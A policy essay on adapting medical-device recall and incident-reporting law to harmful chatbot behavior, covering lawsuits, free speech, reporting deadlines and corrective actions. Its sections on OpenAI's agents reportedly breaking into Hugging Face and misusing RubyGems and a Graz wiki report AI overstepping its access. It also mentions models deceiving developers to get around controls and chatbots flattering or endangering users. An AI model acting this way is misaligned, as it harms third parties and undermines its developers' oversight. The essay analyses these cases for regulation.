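In Reason's view, a wellness chatbot falls outside device law because its maker doesn't intend it to diagnose or treat a specific disease. The research institute Data & Society disagrees with this test. Its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* reports that language models regularly function as mental health tools whatever their developers call them, and that many developers choose words like "wellness" or "companionship" to avoid the device rules.

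A scheme for AI models could avoid this dispute by using foreseeable use, rather than intended use, as its test. The companies' own statistics would then be evidence against them. For example, OpenAI has published an estimate of how many of its users talk about suicide each week, so it would struggle to argue that this use is unforeseeable.

Even when a use is foreseeable, regulators still need a standard for judging the model's response. They could use the company's own promises in place of a device's specification. For example, OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and a regulator could treat serious departures from it as malfunctions. But companies could then protect themselves by promising less.

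In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. The attorneys general mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, with particular emphasis on claims made to parents, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Suing over safety claims avoids part of the problem that harm varies by user, because a company can mislead all its customers about a risk that will injure only a few.

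### Fixes that make things worse for others

Even if a regulator can show that a model fails one group, the obvious correction may harm another. Refusing to answer the painkiller question protects the person at risk of suicide but leaves the parent without an answer.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people ask the question in a week and 100 of them are at risk of suicide. A plain answer contributes to serious harm for one in 100 of the people at risk. A refusal prevents that harm but seriously harms one in 5,000 of the others, perhaps because a parent waits too long before calling a doctor. The third option is a filter that correctly flags 90% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

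| What the model does | Serious harms, people at risk | Serious harms, others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everyone | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Refuses only people it flags | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A regulator that measured harm only among people at risk would choose the policy of refusing everyone, which is the worst of the three. The filter does much better, although 495 of the 585 people it flags aren't at risk. Instead of refusing, a real model could also respond more gently, such as by giving emergency advice and asking whether the person is safe. One of the psychiatrists worried that a cold response drives people away, and a gentler one would help with that.

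The same conflict arises when a company excludes a whole group. Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, barred users under 18 after families sued over harm to minors. The think tank ITIF argues in *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* that such bans cut young people off from round-the-clock support. It cites a survey in which 72% of young people had tried an AI companion, many out of curiosity or for fun and some for emotional support. The 72% figure shows how many might lose something, but doesn't measure how much the support helped them.

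The original behavior is still harmful, but a correction needs testing on the people it might hurt as well as the people it should protect.

### Causation in a single case

When someone dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, it is often impossible to know whether they would have died without it. They may have been ill, lonely, or in trouble they never mentioned to the chatbot. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defense side, lists causation among the traditional principles that still limit product liability lawsuits against generative AI companies.

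The litigation over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, shows how specific questions about a chatbot's role in harm can get. A state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal case whether it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the federal case because he doubted that the state proceedings would resolve everything in it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

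Companies tend to respond to a single case by citing how their models perform on average. After the Gavalas family sued Google over a suicide, the company wrote in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that its models "generally perform well" in such conversations but are not perfect. The family claims that the chatbot's tone changed after Gavalas started using its voice version, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. A model could perform well in general and still have contributed to this death, so its average performance can't establish whether it did.

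To decide on a correction, however, a regulator mainly needs to know whether the behavior raises the risk across a group. It doesn't have to settle whether the behavior caused a particular injury. Under the device rules, a manufacturer must report an injury if its product may have been a factor, a much lower standard than a plaintiff has to meet.

For example, in an exploratory analysis of the letters that Cheng and colleagues collected, 75% of participants who got the less flattering responses apologized or admitted fault to the other person, compared with 50% of those who got the flattering ones. So the flattery probably prevented an apology or admission of fault from about a quarter of the people who received it, but nobody could identify which people. Researchers can't ethically run randomized experiments that expose suicidal people to responses they expect to be dangerous, so the evidence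 for the gravest harms will usually be weaker than this.

### Chatbots as products in court

The first important US ruling came from the District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that its app was a service and therefore outside product liability law.

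The judge accepted that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. But Garcia had also complained about the app's design. She alleged that it didn't confirm users' ages, that users couldn't report problems or exclude indecent content, and that the characters imitated human habits such as stuttering. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects, and therefore treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app, but not for claims that arose from the ideas or expressions in it.

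This distinction works well for a missing age check but less well for a wrong insulin dose or an encouraging reply to a suicidal person, where the words themselves cause the harm. A similar difficulty arose in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), where a federal appeals court refused to treat an encyclopedia of mushrooms as a product, although two readers who relied on it had needed liver transplants. The same court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. People can use a chatbot like an encyclopedia or like a chart, sometimes within the same conversation.

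*Garcia* was also a preliminary ruling, in which the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. No trial followed because Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026 (Tech Justice Law Project, *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup*, 2026). The legal guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Chambers, 2026) treats the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending an approach from social media cases to AI. One trial court's decision is weak support for that, especially since the judge herself noted that courts disagree about whether social media platforms are products.

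In three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI still argued that ChatGPT can't be a product, "much less a defective one", according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against the company, according to the National Law Review. Their joint title, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), doesn't mean that the court has decided whether ChatGPT is a product.

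The UK's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 defines a product as a tangible item that results from a method of production. That would cover a talking toy with an AI model inside, but apparently not a chatbot that people open in a browser. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

These definitions matter less for a recall scheme than one might infer from the lawsuits, because a legislature can write a law that names AI models, just as device law already covers phone apps. That law would still have to be constitutional, and in the United States the harder question is whether a model's output is protected speech.

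### Ordering a change to speech

In a lawsuit, a company pays for harm that has already happened. Under a mandatory recall, the government would order the company to stop its model from producing certain text. If the First Amendment protects that text, an order based on its content would be very difficult to defend in court.

The *Garcia* judge decided that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a sales ban on behalf of her customers. But the company still had to show that its characters' output was speech, and at that stage she was "not prepared" to hold that it was. She found that the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech, and that it had compared its characters to those in video games without showing what made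 them alike.

FIRE, a free-speech organization, argued in a brief that the ruling broke with a well-established First Amendment tradition. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for constitutional law, argues that some AI output may deserve protection, but not necessarily all of it. That seems the more likely outcome. A chatbot's explanation of a political theory is a lot like a book, and a user's interest in reading it doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

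Even if courts protected most output as speech, the corrections that change a model's answers least may be the easiest to defend. An order to stop discussing a subject with minors would be harder to defend than an order to add a way to report problems, because it singles out particular ideas. The Supreme Court has already struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

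Defamation is different because false statements that damage someone's reputation can lead to liability even when a human makes them. In July 2026, a judge ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). An order to stop an agent from deleting customer records would hardly raise a free-speech problem, since the deletion doesn't express anything.

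## Reporting deadlines and what starts them

An American court would probably accept a duty to report harmful behavior more readily than an order to change a model's output, because the company only has to tell a regulator what happened. Medical device law has imposed such duties for decades, and lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have written similar ones for AI. The deadlines range from 24 hours to 30 days. But the event that starts a deadline often matters more than its length, because if a company is allowed to wait for proof, the deadline may not start for months.

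### Deadlines for devices

A US device manufacturer may have to file two kinds of report about the same fault. An adverse event report covers what happened to a patient, or what could happen if a malfunction recurred. A correction or removal report covers what the company is doing about the fault. The EU's serious incident reports correspond to US adverse event reports.

| Report | Deadline | What starts it |
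|---|---|---|
| US adverse event, standard | 30 calendar days | Information that reasonably suggests the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or had a malfunction likely to do so if it recurred |
| US adverse event, urgent | 5 working days | Awareness that the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health |
| US correction or removal | 10 working days | The start of the correction or removal |
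| EU serious incident, general | 15 days | Awareness of the incident |
| EU death or unexpected serious deterioration in health | 10 days | Awareness of the incident |
| EU serious threat to public health | 2 days | Awareness of the threat |

The EU periods are maximums. A manufacturer must report as soon as it finds that its device caused the incident or that this is reasonably possible, even if it finds this within a day.

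In the EU, the reporting deadline is shorter when the outcome is worse. In the US, the deadline for reporting corrections is the same for Class I and Class II risks, and companies only have to keep their own records of Class III faults.

A deadline that depended on the recall class would be hard to apply, because the FDA usually assigns the class after the company has started the recall. The EU avoids this by basing its deadlines mainly on what happened to the patient. A manufacturer can usually find out whether someone died without convening a committee, and it doesn't have to estimate the probability of further deaths first. That would be an advantage for AI too, because the psychiatrists agreed poorly on the likelihood of harm.

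Congress wanted correction reports because manufacturers were fixing or removing products without telling the FDA, or telling it late, according to the notice that introduced the rule, *Medical Devices; Reports of Corrections and Removals* (FDA, 1997). A developer could easily do the same with a hosted model, since users may not notice a change.

A company can't be late in reporting a correction it hasn't started. Tandem's correction report on the t:connect app was due by March 19 or April 1, 2024, depending on which FDA record gives the correct start date for the recall. The rule didn't limit how long Tandem could wait between the faulty release and the recall, a gap of three to five weeks. Only the adverse event rules applied during that period, and they depended on Tandem hearing about injuries or malfunctions.

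eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*, the current text of the federal rule, lets a manufacturer file an incomplete report, explaining why some information is missing and when it will follow. The manufacturer can also state that the report is not an admission that the device hurt anyone. It doesn't have to report an action it has already described in a required adverse event report. Under the FDA's 1997 notice, it also doesn't have to report if it concludes within the 10 days that there was no risk to health and no violation that could create one.

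### Deadlines for AI models

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents with general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws. The table shows the requirements as of December 2026.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts it | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
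| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15, 10 or 2 days | A causal link or its reasonable likelihood, with an outer limit that runs from awareness of the incident | National authorities, or the EU AI Office in some cases | Indirectly postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | "Without undue delay" | A serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
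| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Awareness that the model was involved | AI Office | Voluntary, in use |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of a "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Knowledge of an incident, or facts that support a reasonable belief in one | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect in January 2027 |

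The European Commission's official online text of *Article 73* closely resembles the European device rules. It gives a provider up to 10 days to report a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. The limit is 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and for breaches of EU law that harm people in several member countries. If the AI system is itself a medical device, the provider reports injuries under device law and only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73.

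It isn't clear whether anyone has to comply with Article 73 yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. But the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, doesn't list Article 73 among the provisions it postpones. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats Article 73 as already applicable to AI in some regulated products.

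The postponed provisions include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, though, and Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems. A company could therefore reasonably argue that it has nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027. The Commission's guidance on the article was due by August 2, 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on September 26 that year, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft after the Omnibus.

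Article 55 matters more for a chatbot such as ChatGPT. It applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must keep track of serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Article 55 doesn't specify how many days providers have to report.

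*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets numerical limits on "undue delay" for companies that sign the Code. A signatory has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach (BCLP, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). It has 15 days from learning of the model's involvement to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). It has 10 days to report a death. The company then updates its report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with Article 55, but they can dispute what counts as "undue" delay.

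The two state laws set short deadlines but cover very little behavioral harm. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which has very high thresholds for casualties and damage. It also includes theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Finally, it includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's definition is similar.

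If a chatbot put one person with diabetes in hospital, the incident would probably not meet any of these definitions. But it could well be a serious incident under Article 55, because the EU definition includes serious harm to one person's health, even if the model caused it only indirectly.

### Complaint, plausible link or proof

Suppose the person with diabetes complains to the chatbot's provider on June 1. On June 8, an employee finds the conversation and sees that the recommended dose was far too high. On August 31, outside doctors finish ruling out other explanations for the hospital stay. A 15-day deadline then ends on one of three very different dates:

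| What starts the deadline | Date it starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| First complaint | June 1 | June 16 |
| Plausible causal link | June 8 | June 23 |
| Confirmed causal link | August 31 | September 15 |

A shorter deadline wouldn't make up for starting the count late. If the law gave the company 72 hours from confirmation, the report would be due on September 3. With 30 days from the first complaint, it would be due on July 1, two months earlier.

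Medical device law requires a report when a link between the device and the harm is possible, even if it is unconfirmed. For a standard US report, the 30-day period starts when any employee of the manufacturer becomes aware of the event, so the company can't delay it by keeping the information from its lawyers. A European manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it within the normal time limit.

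Article 73 also accepts a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, and for a death, a suspicion is enough. But the 15 days run from awareness of a "serious incident", and under the Act's definition an event is only a serious incident if an AI system led to it. A provider could therefore claim that it wasn't aware of one until it accepted that its system was involved. The draft guidance mostly closes this gap. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadline starts once the provider knows about a potentially serious incident and considers a causal link at least reasonably likely.

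California's reporting deadline is weaker because it starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, and a developer could argue that this happens only when its investigation ends. New York's law makes that argument harder because its deadline can also start when the developer learns of facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

None of these tests was designed for a company that monitors conversations automatically. If each flag for suicidal intent counted as awareness, OpenAI could owe a regulator nearly two million reports a week, mostly about people its model didn't harm. But if only an employee's awareness counted, a company could leave millions of flags unread without missing a reporting deadline.

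A reasonable compromise would be to start the deadline when a person reviews the conversation, and to set a separate time limit for reviewing the most serious flags. Complaints and lawsuits would need a limit too. When a family sues over a death and quotes the chatbot's messages, the company knows of a plausible link between the chatbot and the death, even if it disputes the family's case.

### OpenAI's reports to the AI Office

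Two incidents from May 2026 show how much room the EU rules leave for interpretation. In one, AI agents run by OpenAI used a dormant wiki in Graz, Austria. In the other, they used RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. OpenAI seems to have reported the Graz incident to the AI Office, but did not report the RubyGems incident.

OpenAI publicly confirmed the Graz incident on September 5. Its leadership had known about it for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in Constantin's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026). On September 7, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026).

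It is not certain which incident that report covered. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, states that OpenAI never reported the wiki incident. It had reported a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Regnier's statement, as relayed by The Brussels Times, could refer to either. But Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes that the Commission specifically confirmed a report on the wiki incident to Reuters, so such a report probably exists.

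OpenAI may have reported something it didn't have to. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) compares the incident with the AI Act's definition of a serious incident and finds that it doesn't clearly fit. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working, and messages on a dormant wiki hardly count as serious property damage. No published account pointed to a violation of fundamental rights either. Constantin makes a similar point about the Code of Practice, whose deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm.

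OpenAI hasn't explained why it filed anyway. Hennis, who writes for a company that sells AI compliance training, suggests two plausible reasons. OpenAI had just promised to disclose more, and the Code recognizes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission has not named the legal basis for the report, and Regnier declined to say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay" or only after the story became public.

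The RubyGems case has clearer dates. The registry stopped accepting new accounts for four days from May 12 and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Independent researchers published their account on September 11. A week later, the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that it had received no formal report, although it knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

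The AI Act may not have required the missing report, although *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says it did. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. If OpenAI is right, there may have been no serious incident. Even if the researchers are right, the closest category in the Code is a serious cybersecurity breach, and an attempt isn't necessarily a breach.

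If it was one, the deadline depended on when the five days started. If they started on May 12, they ended on May 17. If they started when the researchers published, by which time OpenAI could hardly be unaware of a possible link, they ended on September 16, 122 days later. If OpenAI was still entitled to wait until it could confirm the claims, they hadn't started when the Commission spoke to Euractiv.

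A more basic dispute is whether the AI Act covers these cases at all. OpenAI said its investigation concerned agents during training, and much of the Act is written for products on the market. Soares quotes the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The Commission holds that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. This position makes sense for a reporting duty, since a model can reach an outside organization's servers whether or not it is for sale. It also goes further than device recalls, which concern products already on the market.

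The duty to report was already in force in May, but the Commission couldn't enforce it until August 2, when it gained powers that include restricting or recalling a model. By mid-October it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about other incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, reports that the AI Office sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

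OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in, which appears to be its most serious known incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report fairly narrowly. The apparent report on Graz suggests a broader reading, so OpenAI's choices don't reveal a consistent threshold, and the law doesn't set one.

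### Early reports and late ones

The main argument for early reports is that people keep using the model while the company investigates. In the insulin example, 12 weeks pass between the plausible link and the confirmed one. A behavior that causes 1.8 serious harms a week, as in the middle scenario for ChatGPT, causes about 22 in that time. If only one early report in ten is right, and a correct report leads to an immediate fix, each early report prevents about two serious harms on average, which easily justifies the nine wasted investigations.

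In the low scenario, with 0.018 serious harms a week, each early report prevents only about 0.02 serious harms. That is still a benefit, but it could disappear if checking the reports takes a lot of resources or distracts the regulator from a worse problem. If the company would have corrected the model just as quickly without reporting, the report gives the regulator information but doesn't directly help users.

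A system with many users could also generate too many early reports to manage. If one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users complained of a serious injury, OpenAI would receive about 1,200 complaints a week. A regulator that received each complaint separately would probably miss the important ones.

European medical device law offers a partial solution. When similar incidents have a known cause, a manufacturer can agree with the authorities to submit periodic summaries instead of separate reports. It must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could change the device's balance of benefits and risks. For AI, a company could file one report for each harmful behavior, rather than for each person affected, and add new cases as they appear. The rule on trends would suit reporting of users' emotional dependence on AI.

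A company that reports later knows more about the cause, is less likely to blame the wrong model version, and can describe a correction it has tested. Regnier seemed to want this kind of detail when he said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the planned measures. But a company that follows this advice may wait until it has a plan, which conflicts with reporting without undue delay.

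The simplest way to get both a prompt notice and a full explanation is to separate them. Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report, followed by a complete one, and the Code requires regular updates. The first notice could state only what the model produced, what harm someone alleges, which version was involved and whether it is still running. A company can write that in a day and leave the cause and the correction for the full report.

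Early notice also helps preserve evidence. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. This matters a lot for a hosted model, because within days the company may replace the version that gave the dangerous answer. The company could keep a copy for the regulator and still change the live model immediately to protect users.

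Companies will only report early if a mistaken report doesn't harm them too much. The FDA and the EU both make clear that a report isn't an admission. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, which protects companies from embarrassment over false alarms but makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a company rarely reports. Regulators can still ask companies difficult questions, and families can still sue using other evidence.

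A plausible link seems to be the best trigger for the deadline to report serious harm, as long as "plausible" doesn't depend on an expert's overall impression. The deadline could start when the company has both a credible claim of serious harm and a record of the model producing a relevant dangerous output. The insulin case would meet that test on June 8, without anyone having to decide whether the person would have ended up in hospital anyway. The scheme would also need to set a fixed time limit for finding the conversation after a complaint, or the company could postpone the deadline by searching slowly.

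If nobody has misused a dangerous capability, there would be no claim of harm, so the company's own test result would have to start the deadline. As Hennis points out, the Code of Practice already refers to "near misses" as a reason to reassess risks, but it only requires signatories to report serious incidents.

Even a well-designed trigger works only if someone notices the harm. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, brought the RubyGems incident to public attention four months after it happened. According to Hennis, the Code lists monitoring public forums and software repositories among the methods a company may use to track its models after release. But a company can choose other methods, and if those miss the harm and nobody outside the company notices it, no deadline starts.

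## Corrective actions, from restriction to withdrawal

Reporting a harmful behavior doesn't protect anyone until the company changes something. A device company mostly chooses between fixing a product in place and removing it. The provider of a hosted model has more options, because it can block one kind of answer, one group of users or one feature and leave the rest running.

### The 2023 proposal

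The idea of a graduated set of responses for AI models goes back to a think-tank paper. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, borrowed from the way security teams handle computer break-ins and sorted a developer's options into five categories:

1. Restrict users, by blocking some people or admitting only approved ones.
2. Limit frequency, for example with a cap on prompts per hour.
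3. Restrict capabilities or features, for example by filtering outputs or shortening the stretch of conversation that the model can take into account.
4. Restrict uses, by banning high-stakes applications or cutting off tools such as web browsing.
5. Shut the model down, which can mean anything from taking it off the market to destroying it.

O'Brien and colleagues had catastrophes in mind, such as incidents that kill several million people, so their list starts with restrictions and omits simple warnings. They treat monitoring and customer notices as separate stages of the response, and rollback mainly as a fallback for customers. A scheme for behavioral harm needs to list warnings, monitoring, customer notices and rollback too, since most of its cases would be far smaller.

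They also separate containment from remediation. If someone is using a model to design a dangerous pathogen, closing their account is containment, and changing the model so that it no longer helps anyone with such a design is remediation. If the design is already circulating, containment has failed, but remediation still matters because other people may ask the model for the same help.

The proposal left a lot of technical work undone. The 2025 update of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) still listed deployment corrections as an open problem.

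### Nine corrective actions

The table puts the options roughly in order of how much they disrupt a typical user. The speeds are estimates for a hosted model.

| Action | Speed | What it leaves unfixed | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hours | The behavior itself | Very small |
| Closer monitoring | Hours to days | Everything, until someone acts on the findings | Less privacy |
| Output filter | Hours if a suitable one exists, otherwise weeks | Harm that builds up slowly or takes an unusual form | Some harmless answers disappear |
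| Changed instructions | Hours | Conversations in which the model doesn't follow them | Side effects in unrelated conversations |
| Limits on users or uses | Hours to days | Harm to everyone who still has access | Some people lose the service |
| Disabled feature | Hours | The same behavior elsewhere in the product | Everyone loses the feature |
| Rollback | Hours to days | Faults that the older version shares | Recent improvements disappear |
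| Retraining | Weeks to months | Harm in the meantime, and cases that the tests missed | Familiar behavior may change |
| Withdrawal | Hours to days | Harm already done, and copies elsewhere | Everyone loses the model |

The provider of the chatbot that recommends far too much insulin could post a warning within hours, but the model would still recommend the same dose to anyone who didn't read it. Closer monitoring wouldn't stop the bad answers either, but it would show how often the model gives them, which graders usually don't know. O'Brien and colleagues warn that if monitoring raises too many false alarms, the people watching start to ignore the real ones.

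An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it. It works best on harmful content with a recognizable form, such as malware or the genetic sequence of a virus. An insulin dose next to the word "inject" is also fairly easy to recognize. A filter is much less useful against a chatbot that gradually encourages someone to stop seeing their friends, because no single message looks dangerous.

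The provider can also change the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record such a change on January 22, 2026, which made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A provider could also use the system prompt to tell a model never to calculate an insulin dose. But a model doesn't always follow its instructions, and a change to its general manner affects people who had no problem with the old one.

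Limits on users or uses help when the risk is concentrated in one group. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly cap on prompts, and political operatives use the extra capacity to run AI agents against a small country's government. The company then restores the cap for everyone except customers such as emergency services. Character.AI's ban on minors is a real example.

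Disabling a feature is the obvious response to the agent that deletes customer records. The provider can remove the agent's permission to delete files without working out why the model made the mistake, but it has to check that the agent can't still destroy the records by overwriting them.

Rollback only helps if the older version behaves better. It was appropriate for GPT-4o in April 2025 because an update had made the model overly flattering. If every version of the chatbot has recommended the wrong insulin dose, rollback won't fix the error. O'Brien and colleagues note that a company may have to withdraw several earlier versions too if it can't tell which of them share the fault.

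Retraining comes closest to fixing the cause of the harmful behavior, but training on human feedback usually steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. The company also has to check that retraining hasn't caused new problems.

Withdrawal can be fast. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it sent toxic messages, and Meta took down Galactica, a scientific writing model that made things up, after three days. Hardly anyone depended on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be slower to withdraw models that many other products rely on.

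### What companies have committed to

The EU's Code of Practice contains the most explicit commitment. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that finds a model's systemic risk unacceptable will restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". It will also add safety measures, such as output filters, retraining or staged access, and then reassess the risk.

This covers much of the table, but it doesn't link particular actions to particular levels of harm. Each company writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The term "systemic" also excludes many cases, although the Code lists public mental health and nonconsensual sexual images among the risks that companies should consider. After a serious incident, a company must report what, "if anything", it has done or plans to do. It can report that it has done nothing, but the incident remains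 unresolved under the Code's definition, and the company must keep sending updates.

Even so, CSET, the Georgetown research center, described the chapter as going far beyond industry practice. Developers' policies are mostly about dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of twelve policies set conditions for halting deployment, typically that a dangerous capability appears before the company has adequate safeguards. A chatbot that flatters its users or gives a wrong insulin dose wouldn't meet that condition.

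In their frameworks, xAI and OpenAI leave themselves a great deal of freedom in how they respond to incidents. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company "may" revoke the accounts involved in an incident and "may" temporarily shut down a system that would make harm materially more likely. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to an internal response plan and to teams that "mitigate and contain" incidents if necessary, but its section on incidents doesn't specify when the company would restrict, roll back or withdraw a model.

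Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) rates risks as low, medium, high or critical, which looks more like a graded scheme, but the ratings cover only model capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organized around a safety roadmap and externally reviewed risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewrite that introduced this approach, welcomes the added transparency but notes that it still depends largely on the company's own reporting.

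*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) found gaps in developers' voluntary commitments on monitoring and incident response after release. The companies now have written procedures for incidents, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the frameworks "have weak teeth" and that some don't make clear who has the authority to decide. Unclear authority matters a lot for corrections, because a company can lose days if nobody knows who is allowed to switch off a profitable feature.

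### Why severity alone can't choose the action

Device regulators don't match the most serious grade with withdrawal and the mildest with a warning, because withdrawing a product can also hurt people.

Removing a harmful device can be riskier than leaving it in use. In 2019 Allergan recalled textured breast implants linked to a cancer of the immune system, but the FDA didn't recommend that women without symptoms have them taken out, because the cancer is rare and surgery has its own risks. Shortages can create the same problem. When Philips recalled ventilators in 2021 because their foam could break down, the FDA told patients not to stop using them before talking to a doctor. US law also bars the FDA from ordering a device's removal from hospitals if it finds that removal would endanger health more than continued use.

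For an AI model, the comparison has to include time as well, because a company can start some corrections today and others only in months. The total harm over a period has three parts:

total harm = harm before the correction works + harm it fails to prevent + harm it causes

Suppose a flaw in a chatbot causes 1.8 serious harms a week, as in the middle scenario for ChatGPT. The other numbers are invented. Retraining takes eight weeks and then prevents 95% of the harm. A filter takes half a week and then prevents 70%, but causes 0.1 serious harms a week by blocking useful answers. Withdrawal is immediate and prevents all the harm from the flaw, but causes one serious harm a week among people who relied on the chatbot. The table gives the total serious harms over 12 weeks, for this flaw and for one that causes ten times as many.

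| Response | Flaw causing 1.8 harms a week | Flaw causing 18 harms a week |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 22 | 216 |
| Retraining only | 15 | 148 |
| Filter until retraining is finished | 6 | 54 |
| Withdrawal until retraining is finished | 8 | 12 |

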